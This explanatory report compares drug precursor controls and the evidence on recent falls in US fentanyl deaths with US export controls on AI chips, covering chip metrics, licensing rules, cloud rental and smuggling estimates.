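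INCB has tried to respond faster by working outside the treaty's tables. It keeps a surveillance list of uncontrolled chemicals that traffickers are known to use. The list includes whole groups of related substances, and INCB can update it without a vote. In 2024 it also sent governments a list of chemicals that traffickers might substitute for those already in the tables. Its voluntary notice system for unlisted chemicals now regularly alerts 66 importing governments. It has begun looking for suspicious offers on online marketplaces, and it publishes a separate list of laboratory equipment, since a drug maker who changes chemicals still needs reaction vessels and tablet presses. These measures are faster than amending the tables but weaker, because the treaty does not oblige anyone to act on a surveillance list.

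Listing whole chemical families, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, is a stronger response because it also covers substances that nobody has made yet. The best-known test, China's May 2019 ban, applied to finished drugs rather than precursors. It prohibited the production, sale and export of all fentanyl-type drugs except by licensed firms. Seizures of fentanyl shipped directly from China to North America fell from over 116 kg in 2017 to less than 200 g in 2019, according to *Shifting North American drug markets and challenges for the system of care*. Some of that fall may have come before the ban, but the direct trade clearly collapsed.

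American fentanyl deaths kept rising despite the Chinese ban. *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026) describes the ban as creating an opening for production to move to Mexico. Mexican producers bought their precursors from China. The family listing had stopped chemists from tweaking the drug, so the trade moved one step back in the supply chain, to chemicals the ban did not cover.

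### Did a precursor shortage cut fentanyl deaths?

American overdose deaths peaked at an annual rate of about 112,400 in August 2023. They then fell by 40%, to an estimated 66,900 in the year to April 2026, according to Dasgupta. Most of the drop was in deaths from fentanyl and similar drugs, which fell from 72,776 in 2023 to 47,735 in 2024, according to written testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). If a shortage of precursors caused even a third of that one-year fall, it prevented more than 8,000 deaths, and any controls that caused the shortage would be among the most successful input controls on record.

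Vangelov and colleagues (2026), in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, published in *Science*, suggest that there was a major disruption of the fentanyl trade, "possibly tied to Chinese government actions". Their evidence comes from several unrelated sources. US Drug Enforcement Administration data show that the average purity of fentanyl powder fell from about 25% in 2023 to 11% by the end of 2024. Posts about a fentanyl "drought" became much more common on Reddit. Deaths also fell in Canada at about the same time.

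The comparison with Canada is the most interesting part of the case. Canada and the United States have very different drug policies. Much of Canada's fentanyl is made at home, while most of America's comes from Mexico, but the Washington Examiner's *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses* points out that both sets of producers get their precursors from China. A shortage there would affect both countries at once, whereas a new American health programme would not. However, the two countries also had the pandemic in common, not just their dependence on China.

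Peter Reuter, one of the paper's authors, co-wrote *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses* (Midgette and Reuter, 2026), which says that the paper's analysis strongly suggests a supply shock and "less certainly" proposes Chinese action as the cause. A news release from Reuter's university, *Study: Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Led to Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths* (Driscoll, 2026), went further than either account, calling Chinese restrictions on precursors the most likely reason that fentanyl became scarcer.

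Critics of the Chinese explanation doubt that China had done anything effective by June 2023, when deaths began to fall. Midgette and Reuter reply with a DEA assessment that purity declined throughout 2024 and that many Mexican producers were having trouble getting key precursors. This is good evidence of a shortage in 2024, but it doesn't show who caused the shortage or whether China had done anything effective by June 2023.

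The most detailed criticism concerns the purity data. In *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026) reasoned that if purer fentanyl kills more people, deaths should have risen as purity rose, then fallen as it fell. They compared the DEA's national purity figures with fentanyl death rates in the four regions of the United States.

| Period | National purity | Northeast deaths | Midwest deaths | South deaths | West deaths |
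|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 to September 2023 | +102% | −20% | −45% | −15% | +9% |
| October 2023 to September 2024 | −55% | −49% | −48% | −47% | −44% |

In the first period, purity doubled, yet deaths fell everywhere except the West. In the second, both fell. Any two falling series will look related, so the researchers removed the part of each series that its own past could predict, then checked whether unexpected changes in purity came with unexpected changes in deaths. They found a statistically significant link in the Northeast and Midwest in the second period, but none in the South or West, and none in any region in the first period.

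They also repeated the original comparison with consumer price inflation and consumer confidence in place of purity, though neither can cause an overdose. Over the same years, deaths had a correlation of 0.63 with inflation and −0.73 with confidence, both stronger than the 0.37 that Vangelov and colleagues had reported for purity. A simple correlation of 0.37 is therefore very weak evidence that purity drove deaths.

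The purity series may be misleading. In 2023 and 2024 the DEA directed its laboratories to concentrate on seizures of 800 grams or more, which tend to be purer than what users buy on the street. This change in sampling could explain part of the apparent peak in 2023 and part of the drop after it.

These are serious problems for the purity figures, but they don't show that the supply was stable. Each regional test had only 12 to 15 months of data, so it could easily miss a real effect, and the purity data are too poor to prove or disprove a shortage. Dasgupta and colleagues accept that fentanyl may have become weaker in particular places around 2023. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions*, which does not depend on DEA data, also reports lower levels of the drug in people entering treatment.

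Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* raises a different objection, which is that weaker fentanyl does not have to mean less of it on sale. Dealers may be selling as many bags and pills as before with less of the drug in each. The main evidence of real scarcity is the Reddit posts, and the people who write them are not typical of people who use fentanyl. The objection matters less for deaths, since a weaker dose is safer however many bags are sold, than for judging precursor controls, because dealers have reasons other than scarcity to dilute a drug.

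Any explanation that starts in 2023 also has a problem with timing. By Dasgupta's count, overdose deaths had already peaked in 45 states by the middle of that year, and in 25 of them by the end of 2021. A supply shock cannot have started a decline that was already under way. Midgette and Reuter answer that the national downturn made deaths fall faster in states past their peak and reversed the trend where deaths were still rising. The figures fit both descriptions, which suggest that different causes were at work before and after 2023.

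The other explanations also have gaps. Naloxone, which reverses an overdose, went on sale without prescription in 2023, but an early study found that only about 9% of pharmacies stocked it. Rule changes for buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, increased the number of prescribers from about 42,000 to 54,000 a month but hardly changed the number of patients. Dealers were adding more xylazine, an animal sedative that many users dislike, which may have led people to use less. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* points to a long fall in opioid prescriptions, which has left fewer people at risk of addiction. Reuter doubts that demand fell much, and told EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews, that lower demand would have reduced prices, which had not fallen.

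Whether the fentanyl market caused the fall in deaths depends partly on what happened with other drugs. Midgette and Reuter note that deaths without fentanyl have stayed at 21,000 to 22,000 a year since 2018, which suggests that something specific to fentanyl changed. Dasgupta and colleagues say that deaths from stimulants and other non-opioid drugs fell too, as one would expect if society was recovering from the pandemic. These claims may conflict less than they seem to, because many people who die after taking a stimulant have also taken fentanyl, so stimulant deaths would fall if fentanyl became less deadly.

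Only one of these studies estimates how much supply contributed, and its estimate is small. *Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality* finds that fentanyl's falling share of drug seizures was associated with about 340 fewer deaths a month, or 9.2% of the decline. The true contribution could be much larger, because the share of seizures containing fentanyl doesn't measure its potency. Supply was probably disrupted to some extent in 2024. There is much weaker evidence that this disruption caused most of the fall in deaths, and even weaker evidence that Chinese officials caused the disruption.

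The length of the decline is also puzzling. Singer argues in *The Overdose Decline and the Limits of Single-Cause Explanations* (2026) that the *Science* paper puts too little weight on how well drug markets adapt. In the methamphetamine studies, most effects of losing a precursor wore off within two years, and fentanyl makers can switch to other chemicals and recipes. Yet in April 2026, almost three years after deaths began to fall, they were still far below their peak. Either fentanyl makers are finding it unusually hard to replace what they lost, or something other than a shortage is keeping deaths down.

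Better market data would help decide between these possibilities, but the United States now collects less than it used to. Dobkin and colleagues measured methamphetamine prices with DEA records of individual undercover purchases. The agency stopped giving outside researchers these detailed records in 2017, so Dasgupta and colleagues had to read purity figures off a chart in a DEA report to test the fentanyl claim.

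## How do controls on AI chips work?

The main controls on AI chips are American export licences. A company must get a licence from the US government, which can refuse, before sending advanced chips to certain countries or customers. Governments monitor drug precursors, such as solvents and cold medicines, in a similar way, but those pass through thousands of traders, while nearly every advanced AI chip depends on the same few companies.

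### The companies behind a chip

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to TSMC, which prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. TSMC or a specialist packaging firm then joins each processor to several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Server makers wire the packaged chips together, and data-centre operators install them by the thousand, for their own use or to rent out.

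Sastry and colleagues collected the market shares below, which date from 2020 to 2023, except for those in the memory row.

| Stage | Main companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% |
| Contract manufacturing of advanced chips | TSMC, Samsung | About 90% and 10% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all, between the three |
| Design of data-centre GPUs | Nvidia | Over 90% |
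| Large AI data centres outside China | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Most |

Lithography and manufacturing are tighter chokepoints than design. Nvidia's share counts only GPUs and leaves out the AI chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, but TSMC makes those too. A Chinese company with a design as good as Nvidia's would still need a factory able to produce it. Sastry and colleagues note that some analysts think factories could make high-end chips without EUV machines, though significantly less efficiently.

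The United States applies rules at several of these stages. Its October 2022 controls covered AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, extended them to high-bandwidth memory in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024).

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security turned to chip factories with its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A contract manufacturer may not know what an unfamiliar customer's chip is for, so the rule presumes that an advanced processor from a designer without US approval is a restricted data-centre chip unless the manufacturer or packaging firm can show otherwise. Chemical suppliers, by contrast, only have to report an order if it looks suspicious.

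### What a licence requirement does

A licence requirement makes a sale illegal until the Bureau approves it. The Bureau publishes in advance how it will treat each kind of application. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant has an unusually good case. Under a presumption of approval, it grants the licence unless there is an unusually strong reason not to, and under case-by-case review it presumes neither outcome.

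The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a presumption of denial for advanced chips going to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and a presumption of approval for most other places that needed a licence. Since November 2023, the requirement has also depended on who owns the buyer, so a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needs a licence just as a sale to its parent does. The Bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this rule in May 2026, apparently because the Bureau thought some sellers had missed it.

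Most of these chips never enter the United States before they are sold, which would normally put them beyond American law. But the foreign direct product rule applies US export rules to an item made abroad if the item is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Engineers design nearly all advanced chips with American software, and factories such as TSMC's use American machines, so an AI chip made in Taiwan for a customer in Malaysia can still need a licence from the US government. A foreign company that ignores the rule risks being fined and losing its own American supplies.

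Allied governments don't always welcome US efforts to control their companies' exports. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes a Senate bill that would have Washington ask allied countries to stop selling chipmaking equipment to manufacturers in adversary states, and apply US controls to those countries' companies if the governments didn't agree. The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, which also sells the older deep ultraviolet machines. For now the allies' cooperation matters a great deal, because the most important machine in the supply chain is made in the Netherlands and the most important factories are in Taiwan.

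### Measuring a chip

To decide which chips need a licence, the Bureau needs a measure that works across designs. Its main one is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 = 15,824, or roughly 15,800 TPP.

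Multiplying by bit length stops a company from changing the score by quoting the chip's speed in a different number format. The H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but each counts for half as much, so the score is the same. The calculation also ignores the doubled speed that Nvidia advertises for data with many zeros, which the chip can skip.

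The October 2022 controls applied to a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition was aimed at large clusters, since training a frontier model requires thousands of chips to share their results constantly. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links. The H800 kept all of the H100's processing power, more than three times the threshold, but its slower links meant Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence.

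The 2023 rule dropped the condition on links, so it covered both chips. It also added a threshold for performance density to stop buyers from combining many small chips that each score below the TPP limit. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. A data-centre chip now falls under the strictest controls if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. A second band covers somewhat weaker chips. A designer can lower the density by spreading the same circuits over more silicon, but then each unit of computing costs more to make.

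Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay within the new limits. The table, with figures calculated from Nvidia's published specifications, shows how closely its chips followed the rules.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Link speed (GB/s) | Caught by 2022 limits | Caught by 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
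| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

The second band starts at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 narrowly missed both thresholds. It was also better at running finished models than its TPP suggests, because TPP measures arithmetic and memory speed often matters more for that task. The H20 can read about 4,000 GB/s from memory, compared with 3,350 for the H100. The US government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025.

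These chips are the counterpart of designer precursors. The Bureau took about 13 months to restrict the A800 and H800, but it had an advantage over drug regulators because Nvidia designed and sold the chips openly.

### From country quotas to licensed sales

The most ambitious version of the controls came in January 2025, in the Biden administration's last days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required licences for advanced chips worldwide and in effect sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners could buy almost freely. China and other arms-embargoed countries stayed under the presumption of denial. Every other country got a quota of about 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer didn't count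 towards the quota, and data-centre companies that met security standards could buy more. The rule also controlled exports of some model weights.

None of this took effect in practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security had given exporters 120 days to comply, until mid-May 2025. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it left the text in place. A copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, checked in August 2026, still required exporters to apply separately for each country with a TPP quota.

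The government formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. It also restored the earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries and added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion to China. American companies' own operations in those five countries are mostly exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The interim final rule also restricts Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres.

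The administration loosened controls on China while tightening them elsewhere. In January 2026 it moved Nvidia's H200, and chips of similar or lower power, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 but faster memory. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The bandwidth limit accounts for memory speed, which TPP does not measure.

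Exporters must also meet a long list of conditions:

- Sales to China and Macau can't exceed half the number of the same chip shipped to customers in the United States.
- The exports must not delay any American order or take up factory capacity needed for American customers.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than stated.
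- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list any remote users from China and six other countries.

Only exports from the United States qualify, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the country on their way to China. This route makes the testing possible. It also lets the US government collect a 25% tariff when the chips enter the country, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

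The US government approved sales of H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, but in July a senior Commerce official told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

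Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that it had stopped shipping them, without saying why or whether the halt was permanent. About 600,000 H200s were reportedly in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them in. Most of these can't have been part of that quarter's sales, because $2.4 billion would be only $4,000 a chip, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under American law these chips are already in China.

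In late 2026, licence applications to sell the strongest chips to China still face a presumption of denial. H200-class chips can be sold there with a licence, but hardly any are being sold. China's own government is also turning chips away, so it is hard to tell how much the American rules are holding the country back.

### Cloud providers as record keepers

Export licences control where chips go, but many developers rent computing power instead of buying chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments regulate AI through the companies that rent it out, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. These providers could verify who their large customers are, record how much computing power each one uses, check that it matches what the customer has told regulators, and cut off customers who break the rules. They could also protect model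 weights from theft.

This depends on what a provider can see. It has billing details and basic data on how heavily its hardware is used. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to distinguish a large training run from inference and to estimate the compute it used, without reading the customer's code. Unless the customer gives it access, a provider can't tell what data a model is being trained on or whether the developer has run a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues hope customers will eventually be able to prove these things through "confidential computing", in which secure hardware verifies what a program did without revealing its contents, but this needs more research.

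The Biden administration began to put part of the idea into practice with its 2023 executive order on AI, which called for providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Customer checks have since returned in a narrower form, as a condition of the H200 licences, to keep forbidden users off particular chips. These checks do little to help a regulator find out which domestic companies are training frontier models.

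Heim and colleagues also note that several leading developers run their own data centres or have close ties to the company that runs the ones they use. Such a provider would be checking itself or its most important customer, so Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to internal use. They also consider international adoption essential, because developers could otherwise move their work to countries with looser rules. Other governments may be reluctant. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, quote France's AI Commission, which complained that the American executive order helped to reinforce "American dominance".

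### Checking where a chip is

A licence specifies where a chip should go, but the Bureau has few ways to find out whether it is still there a year later. A bill by Senator Tom Cotton would require advanced chips to have a location-tracking mechanism and would require exporters to notify the government if a chip was diverted or tampered with. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. In the Senate, Cotton's bill was part of a package of amendments to the annual defence bill, which in September was stalled until after the November elections.

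One proposed method estimates a chip's location from the time a message takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a request, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that only it holds. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The estimate is rough, so a chip that answers a server in Taipei within 10 milliseconds could be in Taiwan or Hong Kong. More servers and tighter timing would narrow this down. The method also can't identify who is using the chip, which could be serving a Chinese company from a data centre in Malaysia.

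Industry groups want Congress to drop the bill. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, led a letter arguing that even the impression of growing government control would make foreign customers distrust American products. This worry is reasonable because a foreign buyer can't easily confirm that a tracking feature does nothing else.

Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that regulators could restrict remotely, or that would run a risky training job only if several parties agreed. Bernabei and colleagues consider firmware that would record snapshots of a model's weights, or whether a training run had passed a compute threshold. They expect companies to resist, as Apple did in 2016 when the FBI demanded its help unlocking a suspect's iPhone, and they conclude that the main obstacle is political rather than technical. That may be true of location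 checks, which need little more than a secure key and an accurate clock. It is much less clear for checks on what a chip is computing, because the technology for them is still unproven.

### What the controls cost

Companies began complaining about the 2022 rule almost immediately, and the Bureau received 43 relevant public comments. One commenter warned that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the rule, so smaller companies would either break it unknowingly or refuse legal sales to be safe. Another estimated that the rule affected tens of millions of components and other items, each of which someone would have to classify. The Bureau denied that the rule was that hard to understand, but it simplified the calculation for chips and published five more warning signs for sellers to watch for.

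One commenter also asked for longer notice before such rules take effect. The Bureau replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. Giving little or no notice avoids the 180-day wait that gives traffickers time to adapt to a new listing under the UN drug convention, but lawful companies have to work out what a complicated rule means after it has taken effect or shortly before.

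Lost sales are the largest direct cost to chip makers. Nvidia reported a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter when its H20 chip began to need a licence, mostly for stock and orders it could no longer use. Buyers in the five newly added countries now face applications and delays, although most have no connection with China.

A more serious objection is that the controls could be self-defeating. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American chips. If so, American companies would lose the revenue that pays for their next designs, and the US government would lose its leverage over the chip supply. The Bureau said it shared the concern about controls that disadvantage only American companies, but that national security had to come first.

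In 2026, Beijing blocked H200s even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. Defenders of the controls can say this shows that Beijing wants its own chip industry whatever Washington does. Critics can answer that years of American restrictions taught Beijing not to rely on American suppliers. Both explanations are plausible. If Beijing would have pursued independence anyway, selling China more chips adds to its computing power but does little to keep Chinese buyers loyal to Nvidia. If the controls caused the change, relaxing them in 2026 may have come too late to reverse it.

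## How have buyers got around chip controls?

Chinese AI companies get around American chip controls mainly by buying smuggled chips, renting restricted chips in other countries, or using chips made in China. In spring 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated how much computing power had come from each route and from foreign companies' legal chip sales to China. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers with that of Nvidia's H100.

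| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable because the sellers publish accounts. The figures for smuggling and cloud use come from simulations, because smugglers don't publish accounts and cloud companies rarely name their customers. ChinaTalk made a second estimate based on the computing power that Chinese models need, which also came to about 2.8 million. Even so, ChinaTalk is confident only that the total is right to within an order of magnitude.

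### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives a higher estimate. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the smuggled total at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the computing power in China, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Researchers estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways, which gave central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. First, they added up the chips mentioned in indictments and press investigations, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations, chips that never arrived and undetected smuggling. Second, they multiplied the number of sellers in China by their likely sales. Reporters can ask these sellers about their business because selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal in China.

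This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The export-side result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, which the researchers estimate at 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The method for the Chinese side comes from the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), whose central estimate for 2024 was 140,000 chips. ChinaTalk built on the same work. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed, also account for about 90% of the chips allegedly smuggled. After news of the Supermicro charges, ChinaTalk's central estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

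Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, because two countries' figures can differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country. Individually documented shipments add up to far less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025.

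The US government has responded mainly with prosecutions. In November 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) said that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. In the largest case, they accuse Supermicro employees of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed most of them on to China. In the indictment, they specifically allege that $510 million of servers arrived there. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations that Epoch AI counted.

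### The Megaspeed investigation

The case against Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is much less settled. According to the Department of Justice, the Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 after noticing signs of possible diversion. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

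The main public evidence of missing chips comes from press reports, quoted by Epoch AI, that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centres. The other 50,000 or so could have gone to China, been in storage or been at a site left out of the count. Epoch AI includes them in its list of allegations, but its model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

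No authority has announced a finding that they did. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences related to suspected false declarations about server purchases. The police warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role at Megaspeed, and Singapore has barred her from returning. Investigations into Megaspeed and six people besides Huang continue. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) says that no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported as of 11 November.

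House Democrats want to know whether the Commerce Department transferred its inquiry to the Justice Department or halted it.

Within days, members of Congress were pressing for at least four bills on chip exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The one aimed at smuggling, the Chip Security Act, would require location tracking. Mollenkamp's *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (2026) reports that a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill would also ban exports of certain very powerful chips to countries of concern.

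Location checks would be useful in a case like Megaspeed, because officials could test whether 50,000 processors were still in Malaysia without counting servers in person. But the checks only work on chips that can respond to a signed request, so they may do nothing about the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably already delivered.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent chips abroad that it could not legally import. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside the export rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chips stayed in Malaysia or Singapore, so they were not exported to China.

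ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips supply more computing power than any other source, and many of them are newer and faster than anything Chinese companies can buy legally. It doubts that companies can use them for large training runs, because data take too long to travel between China and a distant data centre. However, this delay matters little if the training data are already in the data centre. Fortune (2025) describes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with training data on hard drives, planning to build models there and take them home. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports.

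The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. It applies to the chips and not to the rental contract. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip now needs a licence if they know that it will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Computing power becomes significant above a combined 12 million TPP, the chip measure that multiplies speed by bit length. An H100 scores 15,824, so the limit is:

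12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758, or about 760 H100s.

A cluster of 760 H100s is equivalent to about 300 of Nvidia's newer B200s, a tiny fraction of what a frontier training run uses. Running non-stop at 40% of its top speed, it would need almost 13 months to perform 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. It could still train smaller models or serve a modest number of customers. If ChinaTalk's estimate is right, Chinese companies would have to spread their current rentals over about 1,350 data centres to stay within the limit. A well-enforced rule would therefore end most of this trade, unless the Bureau grants many licences.

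Morrison Foerster notes that the limit treats linked data centres as one, so a company can't avoid it by splitting a cluster between two connected buildings. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese customers after buying the chips. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products people see, are exempt if the companies meet reporting and customer-checking conditions.

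The rule separately requires a licence for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, whether or not the buyer will rent them to Chinese customers. This requirement is aimed at smuggling as much as renting, since it lets officials examine a buyer like Megaspeed before the chips leave.

The limit on renting will be harder to enforce. It depends on what the seller knows, and a Chinese company may rent through a subsidiary or a reseller. The rule requires sellers and data centres to investigate who owns their customers (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), but the government doesn't know how much Chinese companies rent today. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power served companies based in China, and none would say. The limit also applies to each data centre or linked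 group, so it has the same weakness as a quantity threshold for chemicals, because someone has to add up what one customer obtains from many suppliers. Reuters reported that Chinese companies had already begun looking for more capacity abroad in November because they feared tighter rules.

What was legal before the rule is also disputed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as protecting "existing restrictions" from circumvention. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about earlier data-centre arrangements contestable, and the 2009 advice seems to support that view. The Remote Access Security Act, another of the four bills, would let the Commerce Department stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Beijing has called the new controls "economic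 coercion", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

### Chips made in China

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes far fewer of them than Nvidia, and its chips are weaker. The table gives 2026 estimates from Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* The last three rows compare Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950DT, with Nvidia's B300.

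| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Their computing power (H100-equivalents) | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Operations per second on 4-bit numbers, best chip | 2,000 trillion | 13,500 trillion |
| Memory speed, best chip | 4,000 GB/s | 8,000 GB/s |
| Approximate price, best chip | $20,000 | $40,000 |

The chips Huawei makes this year will have less than 4% of the total computing power of those Nvidia makes. Huawei's 950DT processes 8-bit numbers about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. But the two companies' best chips offer the same memory speed per dollar, and memory speed helps with running trained models.

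China's own chip production has so far depended partly on getting around the controls on components. High-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's production most. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips Huawei will make this year will contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, and about 510,000 will use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, and thinks that Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had only Chinese memory. Many of the processors in Huawei's best chip of 2025 were also foreign, made by TSMC in Taiwan.

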